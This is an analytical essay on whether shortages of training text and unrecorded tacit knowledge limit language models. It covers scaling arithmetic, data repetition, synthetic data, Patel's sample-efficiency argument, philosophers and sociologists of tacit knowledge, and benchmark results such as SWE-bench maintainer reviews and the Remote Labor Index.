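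The rule that training compute C is about 6ND, where D is the number of training tokens, still holds if N counts only the active parameters. If the model trains on r tokens per active parameter, then D = rN and C = 6D²/r, so D = √(rC/6). For a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP at 240 tokens per parameter, D = √(240 × 4 × 10^27 / 6), or 400 trillion tokens. The table applies the same formula to other cases. The first column of results uses Epoch's compute estimate for GPT-6 Astra, and the last uses the amount of compute at which Epoch expected the stock of text to run out.

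| Tokens per active parameter | Trillions of tokens at 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP | At 4 × 10^27 FLOP | At 5 × 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (Chinchilla) | 56 | 115 | 408 |
| 40 (Llama) | 79 | 163 | 577 |
| 120 (one parameter in 8 active) | 137 | 283 | 1,000 |
| 240 (one parameter in 32 active) | 194 | 400 | 1,414 |

The figure of 240 is an extrapolation from two results that may not simply multiply, and no single experiment has measured it. Nesov also expected a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026, but the highest estimate so far is less than a quarter of that. At GPT-6 Astra's scale, five passes over a 40-trillion-token training set would supply even the largest amount in the table, and the model needed less because part of its compute went to reinforcement learning.

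The amount of text in the last column is harder to supply. A developer with 100 trillion good tokens would have to train on them 14 times to reach 1,400 trillion. So the shortage will probably start to limit large pretraining runs in the next one or two generations, and its severity will depend on how much models learn from repeated text.

### Repeating the same text

Estimates of how much repeating text helps usually come from a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises the study as finding that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as having four times as much text, and that the benefit of further passes fades quickly. Nesov reads the same study as showing some benefit up to about 15 passes. The standard scaling law can't show how much repetition helps because, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points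 out, it counts a token the same way whether the model sees it for the first time or the tenth.

Too much repetition can make a model worse. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens of web text. Its error on new text fell at first, then rose as the model overfitted, meaning it memorised details of the training text that didn't help it predict other text. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula doesn't predict this rise because they removed most of the overfitted runs before fitting it.

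Repeating good text is still often better than adding lower-quality text. A discussion under Nesov's post cites a result from the 2023 study in which training twice on the half of a dataset most similar to Wikipedia worked better than training once on all of it.

These experiments used fewer than a trillion tokens, and repetition may work less well on larger training sets. One commenter on Nesov's post suggests that a set of 40 trillion tokens already repeats the same ideas in different words. It may have twenty explanations of the Schrödinger equation, and a model has little left to learn about the equation after the first ten. Another commenter replies that some things appear only once in every hundred billion tokens, so a model still benefits from each further occurrence. Specialised knowledge is often this rare, so extra passes could help most with it. No published experiment has tested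 either idea at the scale of a leading model.

### Text written by models

Developers can also have models write training text. OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Some synthetic text rewrites existing documents, and some consists of new problems with worked solutions. A.X K2's developers used stronger open models to generate some of their synthetic text.

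The best-known danger is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose the rarer parts of what people wrote. Suppose one document in a million describes an unusual disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. In that case, a second model trained only on those documents would learn nothing about the disease, and neither would later models trained only on its output. Common material survives much better than specialist material. DeepSeek filtered batches of automatically generated pages out of its web data partly to avoid collapse.

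Collapse is much less of a threat when developers keep the human text and add synthetic text to it. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model had a lower error than the first model. In 2025 Yang and colleagues trained a model to write one document from another on a related subject, and mixed its output into the training set. On question-answering tests, models with 3 and 6 billion parameters achieved up to about 60% of the gain they would have got from 20 times as much new text.

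A model can learn from text that contains no new facts, because it seldom extracts everything from its training text. A second version of that text can make a connection easier to learn. For example, if one document describes a drug's effect and another describes a patient's condition, a synthetic document can discuss both.

New information has to come from outside the model. In mathematics and programming, a checker can supply it by showing which of the model's answers are right. AlphaGeometry, a program that solves geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic data in this way. In subjects without a reliable checker, a model's mistakes can enter the training set. Synthetic text can therefore increase the supply of training data and sometimes improve its quality, but a model can't write down an engineer's unrecorded reasons for rejecting a design unless it has a way to discover them.

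### Patel's argument about sample efficiency

The shortage of training text would hardly matter if models learned as efficiently as people. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that models are nowhere near that efficient and may not be getting closer.

Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. DeepSeek-V4 trained on 33 trillion, about 165,000 times a person's total, and 200 trillion would be a million times that total.

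Patel argues that a low starting point can't fully explain why models need so much data, because they also need a great deal for each skill they add after pretraining. An educated adult can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, but developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking guides for a single kind of office work. A model may then attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. Patel concludes that AI has improved mainly because developers have collected and generated more and better data, and that reinforcement learning is largely another way to generate it.

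As further evidence, Patel notes that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can obtain training data by querying a model, but they can't copy its developer's methods that way. However, developers also learn methods from published research, which weakens the argument. DeepSeek's report, for instance, describes its network design and training procedure in detail.

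The larger claim is hard to confirm or refute by measuring progress, because gains from better data look much like gains from better methods. If most of the gains came from better data, the models' ability to learn has improved much less than their performance.

### Why larger models can't close the gap

Larger models learn more from each token, but Patel argues that even unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed only about tenfold. This follows from the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. He is responding to people who expect size alone to bring models up to human efficiency, because the human brain has about 100 trillion connections and a leading model has, by his guess, about 5 trillion parameters.

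1. When a developer divides compute in the best way, αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The error from limited size is then β/α times the error from limited data, and the total reducible error is (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
2. With unlimited parameters, the error from limited size disappears. If the larger model trains on D′ tokens, its reducible error is B/D′^β.
3. For the two models to be equally good, B/D′^β must equal (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Rearranging gives D/D′ = ((α + β)/α)^(1/β).

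Hoffmann and colleagues' published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, imply a data saving of about 8.5-fold. Besiroglu and colleagues' re-estimates, 0.348 and 0.366, imply about 7.1-fold. The larger saving would reduce DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion training tokens to about 3.9 trillion, still about 19,000 times as many as a person encounters.

The derivation starts from a model with the best balance of size and data. Many commercial models are too small for their training sets by that standard, so they would gain more from extra parameters. For a model trained with ten times the best number of tokens per parameter, the same formula gives a saving of about 30 times. That is considerably larger than Patel's figure, but it still leaves a gap of several thousand times.

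The formula also implies a limit on how much developers can improve models by making them larger after running out of text. An infinitely large model trained on a fixed amount of text would be as good as a balanced model trained on 8.5 times as much. Training that balanced model would take about 50 times the compute needed to train a balanced model on the original text. Epoch puts the limit at up to about 100 times the compute. Developers who have used all the text could therefore keep improving their models for a while by making them larger, but the gains would shrink.

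Two features of the formula weaken the comparison with people. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models trained with standard methods on text that was mostly new to them, and other methods could have different exponents. The formula also holds the error in predicting text constant, but few people, even after 200 million words of experience, could guess the next word of a random web page as well as a language model does. People have acquired different abilities, and nobody knows how much text a model would need to match only those.

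### What people bring to a new task

A common reply to Patel is that people don't start from nothing. Evolution has been shaping the brain for hundreds of millions of years, so pretraining has to supply what people get from evolution as well as what they learn in childhood. Patel answers that the human genome is too small to store the equivalent of a trained network, since it is about 3 gigabytes and a leading model takes up terabytes.

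Even a small genome could hold useful instructions for how a brain should learn and what it should pay attention to, and evolution may have needed an enormous amount of trial and error to find them. Patel accepts a version of this view, in which evolution found the right settings and goals for learning. If he is right, developers lack better learning methods more than they lack data, but we can't tell from the genome's size how hard those methods would be to find.

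Much of what looks like fast learning in people also depends on earlier experience. In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues changed the graphics of a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and keys. The rules stayed the same, but the time needed to finish rose from under two minutes to more than twenty. Similarly, a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has already spent 16 years moving about in the world. Patel counts those 16 years and still finds that self-driving systems have needed at least a thousand times as much data. Cars are a difficult comparison, however, because a model that runs on a car's own computer must be fairly small, and small models need more data.

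Counting what people see, hear and feel would also narrow the gap. Patel estimates this would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, DeepSeek-V4's training set would be only 330 times as large. But people born blind or deaf take in far less of this information and are just as intelligent, so Patel doubts that the volume of sensory data explains much.

That is good evidence against the importance of vision or hearing in particular. It is weaker evidence against the importance of experience in general, because a blind child still handles objects, moves around and finds out what happens after each action. A child can also ask about whatever is confusing, while a model in pretraining gets whatever document comes next. The useful part of human experience may be a small amount of well-chosen information, which a count of tokens would not measure.

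### Learning from the prompt, and spreading the cost

Models can learn quickly from text in the prompt. If a user includes the manual for an unfamiliar programming tool, a good model can often use the tool after a single reading, without any change to its parameters. Pretraining has already given it general ways to recognise and apply patterns, much as schooling helps an adult learn from a manual. It is therefore unfair to compare an educated adult with an untrained network, and a trained model can look about as efficient as a person when learning from a prompt.

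The amount a model can learn this way is limited. DeepSeek-V4 can process about a million tokens at once. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, that is about 400 hours of the language a person encounters, or ten working weeks, while an apprenticeship lasts years. The model also loses what it has learned when the conversation ends, unless someone supplies the text again or trains the model further on it. And the material has to be available as text, images or sound that the model can process.

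The disagreement is therefore mostly about difficult skills. Reading a manual is enough to learn a tool's commands, but learning to use the tool reliably may take long practice, and Patel's examples of expensive training concern this second kind of learning. Better pretrained models may need fewer examples for each new skill, but developers have not published the figures that would show whether the number is falling.

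Inefficient training can also be profitable, because a developer can train a model once and run it in billions of sessions, while a person can hold only one job at a time. If teaching a model a common office task cost $50 million and customers had it do the task a billion times, training would add five cents to each use. Patel agrees, and thinks this explains why AI companies' revenue is growing so fast despite the inefficiency.

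Training a model in a rare skill costs much more per use. If a skill cost $50 million to train and customers used it only 100,000 times, training would cost $500 per use. Rare skills usually have fewer recorded examples as well. A procedure that only one factory follows may have a few dozen examples and be used a few hundred times a year. Many jobs mix common tasks with unusual ones like this, which is partly why Patel expects demand for human software engineers to be higher in 2028 than it is now.

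### Experiments on learning from less

Because text has been plentiful, developers have usually tried to save compute rather than data. Kim and colleagues asked how they would train a model with a fixed amount of text and no limit on compute. They mostly used 200 million tokens, which happens to be about Patel's estimate for a person.

Their first improvement was much stronger weight decay, which pulls each of a network's parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorisation. The best setting for their largest models was more than 30 times the usual one. With it, models kept improving as they got larger, whereas previously the larger ones had begun to overfit. The second improvement was to train several models separately, as an ensemble, and average their predictions. Each model learns somewhat different patterns from the same text, so their mistakes partly cancel out.

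| Method | Lowest error, by extrapolation | Data saving at that limit | Data saving of the best model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, with repetition | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Stronger weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times | 2.09 times |
| Stronger weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 times | 3.75 times |

The headline saving of 5.17 times is an estimate for an unlimited number of models of unlimited size. The best measured saving was 3.75 times, using five models of 1.4 billion parameters each. A single 300-million-parameter model, trained partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight, kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage without the need to run many models at once.

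The result of a further test is less impressive than it looks. The researchers gave an existing Llama model extra training in mathematics, and an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens beat a single model trained on 73 billion. They describe this as a 17.5-fold saving in data, but they had improved the training settings only for the smaller dataset. Smaller batches alone produced nearly 40% of the gain over the original settings, and might also have helped the model trained on 73 billion tokens.

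Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a larger data saving from a project with the same aim. An ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model would from a billion. Q Labs reached this tenfold saving within a few weeks of starting, which suggests that researchers had missed some fairly easy improvements.

It is unclear whether these savings would hold at the scale of a leading model. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens, and DeepSeek-V4's training set, at 33 trillion tokens, is about 20,000 times larger. Their fitted curves suggest the saving stays constant as the data grow. However, the curves' estimates of the lowest possible error differ by up to 0.07, ranging from 1.89 to 1.96. At 33 trillion tokens, the error on the standard curve would be only about 0.1 above its lowest possible value.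 The uncertainty is almost as large as the error the new methods are supposed to reduce, so the curves can't show how much of the saving would remain.

The method's other difficulty is the compute it needs. Kim and colleagues' best ensemble had 35 parameters for every training token, 700 times the usual ratio. At that ratio, training on 33 trillion tokens would require more than a quadrillion parameters. A single pass over the text would take about 240 times GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute, and the method requires several passes. Leading developers will probably adopt milder versions that save less data, and use the full method only on small collections of valuable data.

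These methods may matter most for small collections. If they cut the data needed tenfold, a model could learn from 1,000 recorded cases what now takes 10,000, and a hospital department or engineering firm is far more likely to have 1,000. Both groups of experiments measured error in predicting text, and Kim and colleagues also tested school-level science questions, simple physical reasoning and mathematics problems. Neither group tested learning from small collections of expert cases. No one has measured how many examples a model would need to learn an expert's judgement, and these methods cannot help where no examples exist.

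## What is tacit knowledge, and how much of it is in the data?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, or cannot. Philosophers and sociologists studied it long before language models existed, mainly to understand how people learn crafts and sciences. They found several reasons why knowledge goes unstated, and only some of these also keep it out of a model's training data.

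### Ryle on rules and skill

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Gilbert Ryle (1945) argues against the view that behaving intelligently means first considering a fact or rule and then acting on it. He imagines a clever chess player who teaches a weak opponent every rule and maxim that comes to mind. The opponent memorises them and can recite them on demand, but may still play badly, because playing well also requires seeing which maxim fits the position and how to apply it.

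More rules would not solve the problem, for the following reason.

1. Suppose that acting intelligently always requires considering a rule first.
2. People can choose and apply a rule well or badly.
3. To apply it well, they would first have to consider another rule about how to apply it.
4. That rule would need a further rule, and so on, so nobody could ever begin to act.

People do act intelligently, so knowing how to do something can't just be knowing that certain things are true. Philosophers still argue about this conclusion, and Snowdon, in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, questions whether the two are different types of knowledge.

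Ryle held that it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person succeeds, as logicians did when they wrote down rules that good reasoners had long followed. But he argued that having the explanation does not give anyone the skill. This suggests that, for a language model, chess manuals are a poor substitute for records of games, which show players using their skill.

### Polanyi on what people cannot tell

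Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, made the stronger claim that people often can't describe what they know. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives the example of cyclists, who keep their balance without being able to say how.

A cyclist who leans at an angle θ while travelling at speed v stays up by steering along a curve of radius v²/(g tan θ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres at 18 kilometres an hour and 7 metres at half that speed. But a learner who tried to apply this rule while riding would fall before they could measure the lean and work out the radius.

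Polanyi attributes this difficulty to how attention works. A cyclist attends to the road and relies on the feel of the handlebars without attending to it. According to Polanyi, people can describe what they attend to but are unsure or entirely ignorant of what they only rely on. Shifting attention to those details can also spoil the performance, as when a pianist thinks about each finger. If this is right, even experts who sincerely try to explain their work will leave out much of what makes them good at it.

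### The laser nobody could build from the literature

The sociologist Harry Collins found nobody who had built a TEA laser, a new type of gas laser, from written sources alone (*The TEA Set*, 1974). In the summer of 1971 he located seven British laboratories that had built one or were building one. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser early in 1970, and many publications about it soon followed. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff transfers.

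Competition was partly to blame. Some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. One told Collins he had "always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

The other cause was that even the successful builders did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A second laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. A third filed them roughly to shape and a fourth used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both succeeded completely.

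A detail that looked trivial could stop the laser from working. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explains that people working from a circuit diagram naturally left the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from the capacitor to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance, which resists rapid changes in current, was too high. Builders who had seen a working laser used a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

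That advice fits into one sentence and is now in print, so a model can learn it. Knowledge that is tacit in one decade can therefore be written down in a later one. Collins also accepted that someone might have reinvented the laser without help, so the study doesn't prove that written instructions could never be enough.

The gap can last much longer. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a Moscow team that reported quality factors of up to 400 million for sapphire crystals. The quality factor measures how slowly a crystal stops ringing after it is set vibrating. For about 20 years, nobody elsewhere got above about 50 million. Physicists in Glasgow passed 100 million in 1999, after a week in Moscow and two visits from a member of the Moscow team.

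Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- **Relational** knowledge is what people could describe but haven't, because they are keeping a secret or don't realise what the other person needs to know.
- **Somatic** knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle.
- **Collective** knowledge belongs to a community, like the rules of a language, and people acquire it by taking part.

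Most skills combine these kinds of tacit knowledge. A cyclist needs somatic knowledge to balance and collective knowledge to ride in traffic. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book, Collins classifies much of what the laser builders knew as relational. He thinks people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but he sees no prospect of them spelling out collective knowledge.

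### How aircraft makers learned flush riveting

In a chapter of his 1990 book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*, Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian, traces how American aircraft manufacturers learned flush riveting between 1930 and 1950. A rivet is a metal pin that holds sheets together. One worker drives it with a rivet gun while another presses a heavy block, the bucking bar, against the far end to flatten it. Ordinary rivets have heads that stick out into the airflow. A 1933 government report drew attention to the drag they caused, according to *American Heritage*, and manufacturers began to use rivets with cone-shaped heads that sit level with the aircraft's skin.

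Each cone needs a matching recess. A worker cuts the recess into a thick sheet, which is called countersinking, or presses a dimple into a thin one.

Much of this knowledge about flush riveting was written down. *Invention of Flush Riveting*, a summary of Vincenti's chapter on a forum for aircraft builders, covers strength tests and head angles that ranged from 78 to 130 degrees. Berlin's *Flush Riveting Considerations for Quantity Production* (1939) analyses tools, processing methods and production costs. A later Navy manual, *Drilling Rivet Holes*, gives 100 degrees as the standard angle for all naval aircraft. Kitplanes' *Dimpling for Beauty and Speed* gives a rule for choosing between methods, with the limit for dimpling at a thickness of about 0.032 inches. Walt Disney Productions (1942) made a training film about four methods of flush riveting.

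Other knowledge could have been written down but spread from person to person instead. Kitplanes' *The Master's Kiss* gives a modern example, a trick its writer learned from a master builder: shaving a sliver of metal from inside each dimple so that the rivet fits perfectly. The trick takes a few sentences to explain, but until someone published it, it was what Collins calls relational knowledge. A company's reasons for giving up on a tool or a head angle are often relational knowledge too.

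Riveters could learn the feel of the work only through practice. Vincenti describes how they developed a sense of how much pressure to apply. Each rivet takes about three seconds. In that time, according to Purdue News, the riveter may hold the gun at the wrong angle, push too hard or keep the trigger down too long, or the other worker may pull the bucking bar away too early. Someone who has read about these mistakes can still make them and damage the metal.

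Engineers have since turned some of this feel into data or done without it. Assembly Magazine reported that Purdue researchers fitted a rivet gun with motion sensors and stored the readings for every rivet. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design's *Bucking bar advancements improve riveting* describes a gauge that helps less experienced riveters match experienced ones. A company can therefore rely less on a physical skill without anyone putting the skill into words.

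### Expert systems and Polanyi's paradox

Computer scientists encountered the problem of tacit knowledge when they built expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's decisions. MYCIN, which a Stanford team developed in the 1970s to diagnose serious infections, used several hundred if-then rules. Engineers built such programs by interviewing specialists, turning their answers into rules, testing the rules on real cases and going back to the specialists when the program got a case wrong.

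Some expert systems worked well in narrow fields, but getting knowledge out of experts was so slow that researchers called it the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". Experts left out knowledge they didn't realize they were using, a problem Polanyi had described. Each rule also needed further rules about when to apply it, as Ryle had argued. Engineers had to keep adding exceptions, which made the programs hard to maintain.

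In 2014 the economist David Autor used the name "Polanyi's paradox" for the limit that tacit knowledge put on automation. Programmers could automate bookkeeping and repetitive assembly because someone could specify every step, but they couldn't automate work whose rules nobody could state, such as a manager's judgement or a cleaner's handling of an unfamiliar room. Autor's examples of tacit skills included breaking an egg on the edge of a bowl, recognising a bird from a glimpse and writing a persuasive paragraph. He thought engineers could get round the limit by simplifying a machine's surroundings, as they do for warehouse robots, or by letting machines learn from examples.

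### Why machine learning partly escaped

A neural network can learn a rule from examples without anyone stating it. Models learned to identify birds from photographs labelled by birdwatchers who couldn't explain how they recognise a species, and learned to write persuasively from the vast number of persuasive paragraphs that writers have published. But hardly anyone has recorded the force and timing needed to crack an egg cleanly, so models have few examples of that skill to learn from.

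This also limits an argument Collins made in 1974. He pointed out that algebra rests on unstated conventions, such as that x means the same in chalk as in print, and argued that nobody could work out how to use x next from a list of its past uses, even a complete one. That is true of a list, but a network trained on past uses can handle equations it has never met, so past uses can be enough for a learner that generalises from them. Language, Collins's main example of collective knowledge, is a similar case. Models write fluent English although no linguist has written out all its rules. Collins may still be right that people can't put this knowledge into words, because nobody can read a network's parameters as an explanation.

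Learning from results works only if the knowledge affects the results. Suppose an engineer often specifies 3-millimetre plate where 2 would bear the load, either from fear of cracks at the weld or merely from habit. By Bayes' rule, each drawing multiplies the odds that fear is the reason by

P(drawing | fear) / P(drawing | habit)

If both reasons lead to exactly the same drawings, the ratio is always 1, and even a million drawings don't change the odds. Suppose instead that fear leads to the thicker plate in 60% of designs and habit in 50%. If fear is the true reason, the odds in its favour typically grow by a factor of about 7 after 100 independent drawings and more than 20,000 after 500. More data can therefore reveal someone's reasoning only if that reasoning left at least a faint trace in the data.

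### Five places where knowledge can be

Collins sorted knowledge by what stops people from explaining it. Training a model depends more on what evidence of the knowledge exists and who can access it. Some knowledge doesn't exist yet because nobody has done the work that would produce it. Some skills lie in movement and touch. Other knowledge may show in recorded results or only in how the work was done, and its records may be public or private. These differences give five cases.

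| Where the knowledge stands | Example | Would more public data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated, but visible in recorded results | The grammar of everyday speech | Yes |
| Recorded, but private | A manufacturer's unpublished strength tests | Only if the owner releases the records |
| Process never recorded | An engineer's reasons for rejecting a design | Not if it consists of more finished designs |
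| Bodily skill | How hard to press a rivet gun | Text hardly helps, but film and sensor readings may |
| Facts that do not exist until someone acts | How a new kind of bridge fails | No, because someone has to test it first |

One job can involve all five. Collective knowledge has no row of its own because it can fall into several. For example, the conventions of English appear all over the web, but a single workshop's conventions may be visible only to the people who work there.

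Scientific records, like business records, are only partly public. *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, by Georgescu and Narayanamurti, reports that only about 35% of the roughly 170 million publications in the Dimensions database are open access. Just under half are either open access or from publishers with publicly known deals with AI companies. Laboratory notebooks and internal reports are harder to find, and nobody knows how many there are.

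Publishing more papers would add little to the record of how research is done, because scientists almost never write up their failures. A model trained on papers learns mostly from what worked. Georgescu and Narayanamurti propose training one model only on a field's successes and another on both successes and failures, then comparing them on the same tests. They think AI has recently succeeded in mathematics partly because mathematicians document their work well. A published proof contains the steps a reader needs to check the result, though it omits the attempts that failed.

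Video can capture part of a physical skill, and one scientific journal publishes videos of laboratory procedures. But a video shows how a hand moves, not how hard it presses. Georgescu and Narayanamurti expect robots will have to practise in the laboratory, much as doctoral students do.

No dataset contains knowledge that nobody has produced yet. In Invention & Technology's *What Engineers Know*, Vincenti says that people who want new knowledge have to try things whose outcome they can't foresee. In the 1840s, engineers planned a railway bridge in Wales made of iron tubes with spans of 450 feet. Their tests showed that the main danger was buckling in the top of the tube, a problem nobody had studied. Designers of cranes, ships and eventually aircraft could then use the results.

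An inexpensive trial can sometimes establish a useful fact. Engineers glued split peas over the flush rivets of the Spitfire fighter prototype to imitate round heads, and the aircraft flew about 22 miles an hour slower, as Axsom recounts in *The split pea rivet test* from a test pilot's memoir. Calculation can sometimes replace a trial like this when the theory is good enough. Other facts can be learned only by trial. For example, a company has to sell a new product to learn what customers will pay for it.

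### Is tacit knowledge absent from training data by definition?

Many writers say that tacit knowledge is, by definition, absent from training data. Brookings' *Why gen AI can’t fully replace us (for now)* says that someone must extract such knowledge from experts and put it into words before AI can learn or use it.

1. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into words.
2. Language models learn from words.
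3. Therefore they can't learn tacit knowledge.

Words can be evidence of knowledge they never state, so the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, nearly every page of a novel illustrates the order in which English speakers put adjectives, though no sentence states it. Collins's 2001 definition covers abilities that people pass on in person and have not conveyed, or cannot convey, through formulas, diagrams, descriptions or instructions. It leaves open whether the results of using those abilities are recorded.

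Defining tacit knowledge as knowledge that leaves no trace in any record would guarantee that it is missing from the data, but wouldn't help us estimate how much expert knowledge is missing. We would have to check what can be learned from an engineer's drawings, for example, before we could call the engineer's judgement tacit.

The Brookings article offers a way to gauge how much unwritten skill matters. It reviews 102 randomised trials of employment programmes, with 668 estimates of their effects. Differences in design and context explain about 30% of the variation in results, and the article suggests that the experience of the people running the programmes may account for some of the rest. But the other 70% also includes measurement error and every factor the researchers left out, so it is at best a loose upper limit on how much that experience matters. It also doesn't show how much of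 the experience a model could infer from the programmes' records.

Nobody has measured what share of expert knowledge falls into each of the five cases, and the shares must vary widely between occupations. A translator's published work shows most of the skill that went into it, while a riveter's finished wing shows very little.

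## Do models fall short where expert knowledge was never recorded?

If unrecorded expert knowledge holds AI back, models should perform better at work that is more fully recorded in text or code. Test results from late 2026 broadly fit that pattern, but with some exceptions, and other causes could produce much the same results.

### What the argument predicts

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most jobs the training data contain descriptions, commentary and advice, but no record of how the work is done step by step. Programming is the main exception, because code is both the work and the record of it. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," Reed writes. Github is a site where programmers publish code, and a Series B is a round of funding for a start-up.

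Reed's example is Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online. Claude can write persuasively about the game but doesn't play it very well. That is one player's impression, but it suggests checking whether models can do a task as well as they discuss it.

The prediction is only useful if we decide in advance which fields have good records, since otherwise any failure can be blamed on missing data. Mathematics and software have the fullest public records. Office work produces many finished documents but few records of how people made them. Engineers keep most of their drawings and test results private, and manual work leaves the fewest records. Model performance should therefore decline in roughly that order. But benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the types of error are often more informative than the scores.

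### Mathematics and software

GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, leaving almost no room to measure further improvement there. When Epoch AI launched that tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. OpenAI credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems.

This success doesn't fit the prediction neatly, because published proofs leave out the failed attempts. Models have probably made up for the missing attempts by practising on problems whose answers a program can check.

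Software engineers used AI agents in 2026 to rewrite very large programs. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model helped the company's engineers complete migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

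Rewriting an old program is close to an ideal task for a model, because the old program specifies almost everything the new one must do, and engineers can run both and compare the results. Building a program from scratch is harder for models. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, models work alone, sometimes for weeks, to recreate real programs, some with tens of thousands of lines. Bogaart and colleagues reported that the best score by July 2026 was 56%.

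### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

Code can pass automatic tests and still fall short of a professional's standards. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a patch, or change to the code, and automatic tests check whether it works. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

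The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and this time accepted only 68% of them. The study therefore scales its scores so that 68% acceptance counts as 100%, and a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the automatic tests. On average, models scored about 24 percentage points lower in the maintainers' reviews than on those tests.

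Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which means the tests had missed a bug. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Only the second group shows models failing to meet standards that no test expresses.

Those standards were partly available to the models, because much of a project's style is visible in the code they edit. Newer models also followed that style better. Code quality was the main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality. Models can therefore learn unwritten standards, and how well they do so seems to depend partly on how their developers train them.

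The study is a weak guide to what models can do now. Its newest model was Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Each model had one attempt with no feedback, whereas programmers usually revise their work after a review. The study suggests that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also turned down nearly a third of the human patches that had already been accepted, so some of their objections must have reflected personal taste.

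### Office and freelance work

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GDPval in 2025 to test models on work from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals supplied tasks such as writing a legal brief, and other professionals compared the model's work with a person's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, matched or beat the person in just under half of the comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 did so in about 71%. The tasks came with clear instructions and the necessary files, so they tested how well a model can produce a document more than how well it can find out what a client needs.

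Whole projects proved much harder. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. Each includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

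The researchers first tried giving evaluators a detailed marking guide for each project. They dropped the guides because a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. As Polanyi would have expected, evaluators could recognise acceptable work much better than anyone could specify it in advance. The evaluators still agreed with one another 94% of the time, so their unwritten standards were more than personal taste.

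The best agent completed only 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Later agents improved quickly, and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November, citing Anthropic's published comparisons, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

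Better models account for only part of that increase. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer agents professional software, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised the first one's work. It also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models. But a gain this large in about a year is hard to explain if most of the projects depended on knowledge that models could not acquire.

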